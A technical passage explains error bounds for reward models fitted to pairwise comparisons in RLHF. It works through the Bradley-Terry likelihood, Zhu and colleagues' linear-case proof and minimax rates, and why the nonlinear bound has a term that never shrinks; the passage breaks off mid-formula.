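# Estimation bounds for reward functions learned from comparisons: why they loosen for nonlinear rewards, and how Hessian-based analyses try to tighten them

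## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what an error bound promises

Reward learning from comparisons is a statistical method that turns human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" into a numerical score, the reward, which a machine can then maximise. It is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to what people want. Developers first pre-train a language model on text, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its answers earn high reward. Robotics researchers use the same method with trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in place of answers.

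The fitted reward never matches the true one exactly, because people make finitely many comparisons and their choices are noisy. An estimation bound is a theorem that limits this error in terms of the number of comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives such a bound for rewards that are linear in their parameters, and that bound shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows. The paper's extension to nonlinear rewards has an extra term that stays positive no matter how many comparisons there are, and the paper describes removing this term as an open problem. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix that uses the second derivatives of the reward.

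### The Bradley-Terry model and the likelihood loss

A reward model is a function $r_\theta$ with $d$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the vector $\theta$ collects. Its input is an answer together with its prompt, or a trajectory, and its output is one number. For a comparison of two items, write $\eta(\theta)$ for the reward difference: the reward of the first item minus that of the second. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the assumption that the first item wins with probability

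$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(\eta(\theta^*)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters that generated the preferences. Equal rewards give each item an even chance. A difference of 1 gives the first item a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. For trajectories, Zhu and colleagues add up the rewards of the single steps and compare the totals, while Chen and colleagues allow the reward to be any function of the whole trajectory.

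Fitting runs the model backwards, from outcomes to parameters. Take $n$ comparisons, and let $p_i$ be 1 if the first item won comparison $i$ and 0 if it lost. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed outcomes are most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,p_i \log \sigma(\eta_i(\theta)) + (1-p_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\eta_i(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

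Before averaging, each comparison adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed outcome. If the model gave the first item a 73% chance of winning, a win adds 0.31 and a loss adds 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. If people compare a single pair 100 times and the first item wins 73 times, the loss is smallest at $\eta = \log(73/27) \approx 0.99$, where the predicted win rate equals the observed one.

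The search for the minimiser stays inside a ball, $\|\theta\| \le B$. If the first item had won all 100 comparisons, a larger $\eta$ would always lower the loss, so without the ball there would be no minimiser. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the simpler case in which every item has its own score, and proved that the worst-case error of even the best estimator grows without limit if the scores may be arbitrarily large. The minimiser inside the ball is the fitted parameter vector $\hat\theta$, and its error is $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$.

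### Linear and nonlinear rewards

The proofs behind the bounds use derivatives of the reward in $\theta$: the answer stays fixed and only the parameters move. A toy reward is enough to show what these are. Let $r_\theta = \theta_1\theta_2$, which is what a two-layer network with one weight per layer and no activation function computes for the input 1. At $\theta = (2, 3)$ the reward is 6. The gradient lists the slope of the reward in each parameter, here $(3, 2)$, so raising $\theta_1$ by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.03. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, and records how each slope changes as each parameter changes:

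$$\nabla^2 r_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $\theta_1$ from 2 to 3 moves the slope in $\theta_2$ from 2 to 3 and leaves the slope in $\theta_1$ where it was.

The reward $r_\theta = 4\theta_1 + 5\theta_2$ is linear in its parameters, so its gradient is $(4, 5)$ at every $\theta$ and its Hessian is zero. The general form is $r_\theta = \langle\theta, \phi\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the item. "Linear" refers only to the parameters; $\phi$ can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take $\phi$ to be the pre-trained network without its last layer, so training fits only the last layer. Their running example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers could also train the features further. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but set it aside to keep the theory simple. Once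 the lower layers are trained too, weights in different layers multiply one another, as $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ do in the earlier toy example, and the Hessian is no longer zero.

A reward model with a linear last layer is linear in this sense only if training updates that layer alone. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a reward model that adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and is trained for a single pass over human preference pairs. The learning rate, $2\times10^{-6}$, would be oddly small for training only the predictor, so training probably updated the whole network. In that case, $d$ is about 72 billion and the reward is nonlinear.

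### What a bound guarantees

The bounds of Zhu and of Chen are probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees, a kind of theorem that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. Under a PAC guarantee, the error is at most $f(n, d, \delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Zhu and colleagues hold the compared pairs fixed and treat only people's answers as random. An unlucky run of answers can make any estimator inaccurate, and $\delta$ limits the probability of that. In the simplest version of their linear bound, $f$ is a constant times $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. With $d = 100$, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens it by only about 2%.

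Such a bound shrinks, meaning that enough comparisons will bring it below any target error. A bound has a floor if part of it stays positive however large $n$ becomes. For example, $\sqrt{100/n}$ shrinks, while $\sqrt{100/n + 0.25}$ has a floor of 0.50. At ten thousand comparisons they equal 0.10 and 0.51, and at a million 0.01 and 0.50. The 0.50 is only an upper limit on the error, so the true error may still go to zero. The floor may come from a lossy step in the proof, in which case a better proof can remove it without any change to how reward models are trained.

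All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward, and the network must be able to represent that reward with parameters inside the ball. Real annotators fit this assumption only loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may favour a long answer, or a confident one that is wrong.

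Some of these defects are compatible with the assumption. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a reward difference of 0.41 reproduces the split. A shared taste for long answers is also compatible, but the theorem's "true" reward then includes that taste, because $\theta^*$ describes what generated the preferences, which need not be what is good. Cyclic preferences do break the assumption. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model would need a reward difference of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for each of these pairs, but reward differences around a cycle always sum to zero. No reward function fits these preferences, however large the network, so there is no $\theta^*$ from which to measure $\Delta$. Chen and colleagues list as an open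 issue whether a meaningful bound still holds when the optimal parameters lie outside the search space.

Such bounds are useful to anyone who pays for comparisons or trains a policy on the learned reward. The training recipe they would have to cover is now fairly uniform. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard version as a decoder-only transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with a score read at the final token, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, started its Bradley-Terry models from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B and also used them to estimate win rates when choosing between models. Developers could use a bound for this recipe to work out how fast the error falls as they buy more comparisons, and which pairs to show people next. But a bound of the form above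 would not give them a useful number for the error, because with 70 billion parameters $\sqrt{d/n}$ stays above 1 until comparisons outnumber parameters.

### Weighting the error by what the data cover

The Euclidean length of $\Delta$ treats all directions in parameter space alike. Comparisons do not; they carry plenty of information about some directions and none about others. The bounds therefore weight $\Delta$ by the data matrix

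$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\eta_i(\theta^*)\,\nabla\eta_i(\theta^*)^\top, \qquad \|\Delta\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\nabla\eta_i(\theta^*)^\top\Delta\big)^2}.$$

In the last expression, $\nabla\eta_i(\theta^*)^\top\Delta$ is the first-order change in the $i$-th reward difference when the parameters move from $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$, and the norm is the root-mean-square of these changes over the compared pairs. For a linear reward, the first-order change is the full change, so $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences that people judged. Shah and colleagues, who use the same norm for individual scores, note that it is closely related to the error in predicting a new comparison. This relation holds only if the new comparison resembles the old ones.

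Chen and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong otherwise. Four trajectories have the features $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the reward is linear. Half of the comparisons are between the first and second trajectories, and half are between the second and third. The feature differences are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, so $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third parameter does not affect the reward difference in any compared pair, so every value of it fits the data equally well, and an error $\Delta = (0,0,t)$ has $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma = 0$ for every $t$.

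A length that can be zero for a non-zero vector is, strictly speaking, a semi-norm. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, written $\alpha$, measures coverage in the direction the data cover least. It is zero in the example. When $\alpha$ is positive, the Euclidean length of $\Delta$ is at most $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Analysts often add a constant $\lambda \ge 0$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$. If $\lambda > 0$, the error $(0,0,t)$ has length $\sqrt{\lambda}\,|t|$, and every non-zero vector has positive length.

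All comparison data share one blind direction. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every reward difference unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level. Shah and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the scores to sum to zero, and Zhu and colleagues impose the same condition on the parameters. In a neural network, the constant usually sits in the bias of the output layer. This bias enters every reward with slope 1 and therefore every reward difference with slope 0, so keeping it would force $\alpha = 0$. Chen and colleagues omit it from the 84-parameter reward network in their experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

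If people only compare answers to the same prompt, a separate constant added to the rewards for each prompt cancels as well. This doesn't affect a policy that chooses among answers to one prompt, because the constant shifts all their scores equally. It does affect anyone who reads the score as an absolute grade. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

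### Errors in parameters, in rewards and in the policy

If the gradients are bounded, a small error in the parameters implies a small error in the predicted rewards, but the converse is false. In the toy reward $\theta_1\theta_2$, suppose the true parameters are $(2,3)$ and the fitted ones are $(3,2)$. Both give a reward of 6, although the parameter error has Euclidean length $\sqrt{2}$. Weighting by $\Sigma$ does not fully fix this. If people compare the item with another whose reward is always zero, the gradient of $\eta$ at $\theta^*$ is $(3,2)$. Its inner product with $\Delta = (1,-1)$ is 1, so $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma = 1$ even though the two reward functions agree. The norm captures only first-order effects, which the second-order effect cancels in this example.

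The policy error is the gap in average true reward between the best policy and the one that maximises the fitted reward. Chen and colleagues bound this gap by the reward errors on the trajectories that the two policies produce. These trajectories may differ from the ones people compared. In the paper's example, the true parameters $(0.1, -0.1, 1)$ give the four trajectories rewards of 0, −0.1, 0 and 1, so the best policy always produces the fourth. A fit of $(0.1, -0.1, -1)$ gets every compared pair exactly right but ranks the fourth trajectory last, so the resulting policy earns one unit less reward than the best policy.

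That definition also assumes that the policy maximises the fitted reward, but training may not achieve this in practice. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a fitted reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

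## Why the bound shrinks when the reward is linear

For a linear reward, the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ approach the true parameters $\theta^*$ at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, roughly because the loss is shaped like a bowl over parameter space. With unlimited data, the bottom of the bowl would be at $\theta^*$. With finite data, random variation in people's answers tilts the bowl slightly, so the loss slopes at $\theta^*$ and the minimum moves to $\hat\theta$. The distance between the two is about the slope at $\theta^*$ divided by the curvature. More comparisons average out the random variation, so the slope shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The curvature doesn't shrink, so the distance falls at the same rate as the slope.

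Zhu and colleagues state this precisely in their Lemma 3.1, adapting a proof by Shah and colleagues. In the earlier proof, each item has its own score, so a comparison involves only two entries of the parameter vector, whereas Lemma 3.1 allows arbitrary feature vectors.

Let $x_i$ be the features of the first item in comparison $i$ minus those of the second. Then $\eta_i(\theta) = \langle\theta, x_i\rangle$, its gradient is $x_i$, and the data matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of the outer products $x_i x_i^\top$. Let $L$ without an argument be the greatest length of any feature vector, as distinct from the loss $L(\theta)$. A difference of two feature vectors has length at most $2L$ and the parameter vector has length at most $B$, so every reward difference lies between $-2LB$ and $2LB$.

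### The loss curves upward everywhere in the ball

Consider what one comparison adds to the loss, as a function of its reward difference $\eta$. The derivative is $\sigma(\eta) - p$, the predicted probability of a win minus the observed outcome. This is the residual. A second differentiation removes the outcome $p$ and leaves the slope of the logistic curve,

$$\sigma'(\eta) = \sigma(\eta)\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-\eta} + e^{\eta}},$$

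which is 0.25 at $\eta = 0$, 0.197 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.045 at $\eta = 3$. The chain rule then gives the derivatives of the whole loss in $\theta$:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\sigma(\eta_i(\theta)) - p_i\big)\,x_i, \qquad \nabla^2 L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\eta_i(\theta))\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

People's answers affect the gradient of the loss but not its curvature, because the Hessian does not contain $p_i$. For a fixed set of pairs, an unlucky run of answers therefore cannot flatten the loss at any given $\theta$.

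The logistic slope is smallest at the ends of its range. Since $|\eta_i|$ never exceeds $2LB$ inside the ball, the slope there is never below

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-2LB} + e^{2LB}}.$$

Replace every $\sigma'(\eta_i)$ in the Hessian by this constant, and what remains is $\gamma\Sigma$. Along any direction $v$, therefore, the second derivative of the loss is at least $\gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2$. Taylor's formula with remainder converts this into a statement about the finite step from $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$:

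$$L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) - \langle\nabla L(\theta^*), \Delta\rangle \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2.$$

The remainder involves the Hessian at some point on the straight line between the two. The ball contains that whole line, so the lower bound $\gamma$ applies there too. (Zhu and colleagues drop the factor ½, which does no harm because an unspecified constant absorbs it. They also print the loss without the $1/n$ that its gradient and Hessian carry.)

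### From curvature to a bound on the error

Because $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss over a ball that contains $\theta^*$, its loss is no higher than that of $\theta^*$, so $L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) \le 0$. Drop that difference from the Taylor inequality and the rest still holds:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\langle\nabla L(\theta^*),\Delta\rangle \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma.$$

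The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with the gradient measured in the norm $\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}$. It assumes for now that $\Sigma$ is invertible. Dividing both sides by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ gives

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

which is the slope divided by the curvature, as in the picture of the bowl.

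The argument assumes only one thing about $\hat\theta$, that its loss does not exceed the loss at $\theta^*$. It doesn't require any derivative to be zero at $\hat\theta$, so it also covers a minimiser on the edge of the ball. Zhu and colleagues remark that if training stops at a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, the same argument holds with an additive $\epsilon$. Solving the resulting inequality shows that this adds at most $4\epsilon/\gamma$ to the bound on $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$. The extra term matters little for linear rewards, since the loss is convex (it curves upward or stays flat in every direction) and standard methods can make $\epsilon$ arbitrarily small.

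### The gradient at the true parameters is averaged noise

The proof assumes realizability, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities at $\theta^*$ are the true win probabilities and the residuals there have mean zero. If no parameters in the ball matched the true win probabilities, the residuals would have a non-zero mean at every $\theta$, and part of the slope might never average away. The proof also assumes the answers are independent, which is doubtful when one annotator with a persistent quirk answers hundreds of comparisons.

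Collect the $n$ residuals at $\theta^*$ in a vector $V$, and stack the feature differences as the rows of a matrix $X$. The gradient is then $X^\top V/n$, and its squared norm is a quadratic form in the noise:

$$\|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2 = V^\top M V, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n^2}\,X\Sigma^{-1}X^\top.$$

Since $\Sigma = X^\top X/n$, the matrix $M$ is $1/n$ times the projection onto a $d$-dimensional subspace, so $d$ of its eigenvalues are $1/n$ and the others are zero. The noise vector has $n$ entries, but only its component in that subspace affects the gradient. Each residual has variance $\sigma'(\eta_i(\theta^*))$, which is at most ¼, so the expected squared norm of the gradient is at most $d/(4n)$. This bound doesn't depend on which pairs people compared. Badly chosen pairs give $\Sigma$ some small eigenvalues, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ magnifies the gradient in those directions, but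 the gradient is a sum of the $x_i$ and is correspondingly small there.

An expectation is not yet a guarantee with probability $1-\delta$. For that, Zhu and colleagues use a theorem by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*. A random vector is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ if every weighted sum of its (centred) entries has tails no heavier, in a precise sense, than those of a normal variable whose standard deviation is $s$ times the length of the weight vector. For such a vector with mean zero, and any $t>0$,

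$$V^\top M V \;\le\; s^2\Big(\operatorname{tr} M + 2\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(M^2)\,t} + 2\|M\|\,t\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $\|M\|$ the largest of them. The obstacle in proving this is that the sub-Gaussian property controls linear functions of the noise, while the target is quadratic. Hsu and colleagues get round it by bringing in an auxiliary vector of independent normal variables and taking its inner product with the noise after a linear transformation. For a fixed auxiliary vector this is linear in the noise. Averaging over the auxiliary vector afterwards turns the problem into one about quadratic forms in normal variables, whose tails Béatrice Laurent and Pascal Massart had already bounded in 2000.

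Here $\operatorname{tr} M = d/n$, $\operatorname{tr}(M^2) = d/n^2$ and $\|M\| = 1/n$. Setting $t = \log(1/\delta)$ gives

$$\|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2 \;\le\; s^2\,\frac{d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Zhu and colleagues take $s = 1$ because a residual is at most 1 in absolute value. They could have taken $s = ½$, because the two possible values of each residual are exactly 1 apart and Hoeffding's lemma then gives the smaller scale. With $d = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.0141, and for $s = ½$ the gradient's norm is at most 0.059.

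In this bound, $d$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ are added, up to constants. The high-probability bound of Shah and colleagues multiplies them instead, so it grows faster as the required confidence rises. For these values of $d$ and $\delta$, the sum is 103 and the product is about 300. Hsu and colleagues also apply their inequality to ordinary least squares, where people would report noisy numerical scores instead of choosing between two items. The result is the same fraction multiplied by the square of the noise scale. So although a comparison conveys at most one bit, learning from comparisons is slower than learning from ratings only by a constant factor, as Shah and colleagues also conclude. However, the constant depends on $\gamma$ and can be enormous.

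### The regularisation constant

What remains is to allow $\lambda > 0$, so that the norm covers every direction. This adds $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ to the squared error. Both parameter vectors lie in a ball of radius $B$ and so are at most $2B$ apart, which makes the extra amount at most $4\lambda B^2$. Write $u$ for $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$ and $G$ for the gradient's norm, now measured with $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The inequality becomes

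$$\frac{\gamma}{2}u^2 \;\le\; G\,u + 2\gamma\lambda B^2.$$

The bound on the gradient carries over unchanged, because adding $\lambda$ only makes the eigenvalues of $M$ smaller. Solving the quadratic inequality for $u$ gives Lemma 3.1: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Zhu and colleagues leave $C$ as an unspecified universal constant. Tracking the factors through the steps above, with $s = ½$, shows that $C = 3$ is enough.

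At first sight $\lambda B^2$ looks like a floor, since it contains no $n$. But $\lambda$ belongs to the analysis. It plays no part in the fitting, and whoever states the bound may choose it. Zhu and colleagues note that $\lambda = 0$ is allowed when $\Sigma$ is invertible, or when every parameter vector in the ball is orthogonal to the directions the data miss. The individual scores of Shah and colleagues fall under the latter condition. If a chain of comparisons links every item to every other, the data miss only a shared shift of all scores, which the sum-to-zero condition excludes. In all other cases Zhu and colleagues suggest

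$$\lambda = \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{B^2\gamma^2 n}.$$

This makes the two terms under the root equal, so the bound is $\sqrt2$ times what the first term alone would give and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

Letting $\lambda$ go to zero adds no information to the data. In the four-trajectory example of Chen and colleagues, no comparison involves the third parameter. With the suggested $\lambda$ and $C = 3$, the lemma limits the error in that parameter to about $4.2B$, which is weaker than the $2B$ limit the ball already gives. The bound in the $\lambda$-norm goes to zero because the norm gives this parameter less and less weight, but the error itself need not shrink.

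In the linear case, a bound in the $\Sigma$ norm doesn't need a positive $\lambda$. The gradient is a linear combination of the $x_i$, so its inner product with $\Delta$ doesn't depend on any part of $\Delta$ orthogonal to all of them. The Cauchy-Schwarz step can therefore use a pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma$, which inverts it only on the directions the data cover. A positive $\lambda$ is convenient for the pessimistic policies of Zhu and colleagues, which use $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$ to penalize answers that the data cover poorly.

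### The price of a small slope constant

For a linear reward, $LB$ is the largest reward a single item can have under the ball and the feature bound. The constant $\gamma$ falls roughly like $e^{-2LB}$, and the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows like $1/\gamma^2$.

| $LB$ | Highest win probability allowed | $\gamma$ | Comparisons needed, relative to $LB = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 1 |
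| 2 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 35 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5.3 million |

The last row is a slightly unfair comparison, because a larger absolute error is acceptable when rewards range more widely. If the permitted error grows in proportion to $LB$, the factor falls to about 210,000. The exponential growth still starts early. If a class of rewards allows a 99% win rate for even one pair, its $\gamma$ is at most $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$.

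The statement of Lemma 3.1 gives the wrong formula for $\gamma$, with $LB$ in the exponents where the proof has $2LB$. The ICML version of Zhu and colleagues' paper has the same discrepancy. The proof is right, because the difference of two feature vectors can be twice as long as either of them. At $LB = 5$, the printed formula gives $\gamma$ as 0.0066, which is about 150 times too large and understates the required $n$ by a factor of about 21,000.

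Even for $LB = 1$ the guarantee is modest. In the example with 100 parameters and 10,000 comparisons, the gradient's norm was at most 0.059, and multiplying by $2/\gamma$ gives an error of up to 1.13, when reward differences in this class never exceed 2 in size. With a million comparisons, the bound falls to 0.11.

Part of this penalty reflects a real difficulty in estimating large reward differences. If the true difference is 10, the weaker item wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it has won a few times, a difference of 10 is hard to tell from one of 12. Shah and colleagues explain informally that errors blow up when scores may be arbitrarily large because very small probabilities are hard to estimate.

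Much of it, though, comes from the proof. Suppose people compare a single pair 10,000 times and the true difference in reward is 1. The norm $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ is then the error in that one difference. The large-sample theory of maximum likelihood, which Zhu and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, puts this error below 0.044 in 95% of cases. At the same confidence, the argument above, with its constants tracked, gives a bound of 0.31 for $LB = 1$ and 712 for $LB = 5$. Enlarging the ball changes the worst case that the proof must allow for, but has practically no effect on the estimate, which is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses either way.

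The bound is looser than it needs to be because the proof treats noise and curvature separately. At $\theta^*$, a comparison's residual has variance $\sigma'(\eta)$, and its contribution to the curvature is scaled by the same factor, so a comparison that adds little curvature also adds little noise. But the proof combines the noise level of an even contest with the curvature of the most lopsided one. Treating them together would give a squared-error bound of order $d/(\gamma n)$ at worst for large $n$, instead of $d/(\gamma^2 n)$, and nearer $d/n$ where most contests are close. Proofs based on self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change, achieve much of this improvement.

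### No estimator has a better rate

Perhaps some cleverer estimator than maximum likelihood could beat $\sqrt{d/n}$. Zhu and colleagues say that an argument like one by Shah and colleagues rules this out. In the journal version of their paper, Shah and colleagues prove that for large enough $n$, and for any estimator whatsoever, some true score vector makes the expected squared error at least a constant times $d/(\zeta n)$. Here $\zeta$ is the steepest slope of the win-probability curve divided by $F(1-F)$, with $F$ the highest win probability that the model allows. For the Bradley-Terry model this works out as $\zeta = 1/(4\gamma)$. (As sample values for scores up to 1, the paper prints $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\zeta = 1.43$, but its formulas give 0.105 and 2.38.)

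The proof uses a Fano argument, which reduces estimation to identifying one candidate from a finite set. Shah and colleagues construct about $e^{0.3d}$ candidate score vectors, any two of which are at least a certain distance apart in the $\Sigma$ norm. If an estimator's error were always well below half that distance, its estimate would identify the candidate that generated the data, which requires information of order $0.3d$, the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the candidates are close enough together that $n$ comparisons provide at most about $0.01d$. Most identifications must therefore be wrong, so the error must be at least of the order of the spacing. Information grows with $n$ times the squared spacing, so holding it at $0.01d$ makes the squared spacing of order $d/n$.

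The two bounds scale the same way with $d$ and $n$ but differently with $\gamma$. Shah and colleagues call their bounds sharp up to constants, but they count $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ among the constants. Their upper bound on the squared error is of order $\zeta^2 d/(\gamma^2 n)$. Lemma 3.1 has no $\zeta^2$ factor because residuals never exceed 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. The lower bound can also be improved easily if $n$ is larger. A large ball contains every smaller one, so the worst case over the large ball is at least as bad as over a small ball, for which $\zeta$ is close to 1. After both adjustments, the bounds still differ by a factor of order $1/\gamma^2$, about 90 at $LB = 1$. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved all the lower bounds and confirmed one direction of a conjecture by Shah and colleagues.

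### Where the proof relies on linearity

For a general reward, the chain rule gives the loss's Hessian an additional sum:

$$\nabla^2 L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\eta_i)\,\nabla\eta_i\nabla\eta_i^\top \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\sigma(\eta_i)-p_i\big)\,\nabla^2\eta_i.$$

The additional sum is the residual-weighted Hessian. It is the only part of the curvature that could be negative or depend on people's answers. A linear reward has $\nabla^2\eta_i = 0$, so the sum is zero.

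Linearity also keeps $\nabla\eta_i$ equal to $x_i$ at every $\theta$. The proof measures noise at $\theta^*$ and curvature at an unknown point between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$, and it can use one matrix $\Sigma$ for both only because the gradients are the same at both points. For the toy reward $\theta_1\theta_2$, the gradient is $(3,2)$ at $\theta = (2,3)$ but $(2,3)$ at $\theta = (3,2)$. A step along $(3,-2)$ changes the reward to first order at $\theta = (2,3)$ but not at $\theta = (3,2)$, so no positive constant can serve as $\gamma$ between the two gradients' outer products.

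## Where the nonlinear bound gets a term that never shrinks

The linear proof relied on a nonnegative lower bound for the loss's curvature between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. For a nonlinear reward, the curvature can be negative. Zhu and colleagues handle this in an appendix by allowing for the most negative curvature possible, and this allowance becomes the term in the error bound that never shrinks.

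### How the loss can curve downward

The loss's Hessian is the sum of an outer-product part, the average of $\sigma'(\eta_i)\,\nabla\eta_i\nabla\eta_i^\top$, and the residual-weighted Hessian, the average of $(\sigma(\eta_i)-p_i)\,\nabla^2\eta_i$. Along any direction $v$, the outer-product part is never negative, because each comparison adds $\sigma'(\eta_i)(\nabla\eta_i^\top v)^2$. The residual-weighted Hessian can have either sign. For example, if the first item won and $\eta$ curves upward along $v$, the residual $\sigma(\eta)-1$ is negative and the second derivative of $\eta$ is positive, so their product is negative. If the residual-weighted Hessian is negative enough along $v$ to outweigh the outer-product part, the loss curves downward in that direction.

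The toy reward $\theta_1\theta_2$ shows this clearly. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so a residual of either sign adds downward curvature to the loss in some direction. When people compare the item with another whose reward is always zero, the gradient of $\eta$ is zero at $\theta = (0,0)$, so the outer-product part vanishes and only the residual-weighted Hessian remains. Unless the two items have won equally often, the loss has a saddle there, curving up in one direction and down in another.

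The lack of convexity affects training as well as the proof. The bound applies to the $\hat\theta$ with the lowest loss in the whole ball, or to one whose loss is within some small $\epsilon$ of that. Gradient descent on a nonconvex loss may stop in a local minimum, and the theory gives no bound on $\epsilon$ in that case.

### The assumption and the theorem

Assumption A.1 of Zhu and colleagues limits the reward and its first two derivatives. For every $\theta$ in the ball and every item,

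$$|r_\theta| \le b_0, \qquad \|\nabla r_\theta\| \le b_1, \qquad \|\nabla^2 r_\theta\| \le b_2.$$

The constant $b_0$ replaces $LB$ from the linear case. It keeps every reward difference between $-2b_0$ and $2b_0$, so the logistic slope never falls below $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-2b_0}+e^{2b_0})$. The proof uses $b_2$ to limit both the size of the residual-weighted Hessian and how much $\nabla\eta$ changes as $\theta$ moves. It uses $b_1$ only to calculate the effect of that change in the gradient. A linear reward satisfies the assumption with $b_0 = LB$, $b_1 = L$ and $b_2 = 0$.

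These limits are demanding because they must hold over the whole ball. If a network multiplies one weight per layer across $m$ layers, with $m \ge 2$, its $b_2$ grows like $B^{m-2}$. Strictly speaking, the assumption excludes networks with ReLU activations, because they have kinks where the Hessian doesn't exist. Some parametrisations have no finite $b_1$ or $b_2$. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) differentiates a preference loss with respect to the policy's probabilities. The second derivative can be negative, and neither the gradient nor the Hessian has a general upper limit, because the probability of the preferred answer appears in a denominator.

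Under Assumption A.1, Theorem A.2 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \Big(\lambda + \frac{b_2}{\gamma} + b_1b_2B\Big)B^2}.$$

Setting $b_2 = 0$ recovers the linear lemma. Otherwise, letting $n$ grow and $\lambda$ go to zero leaves a floor of

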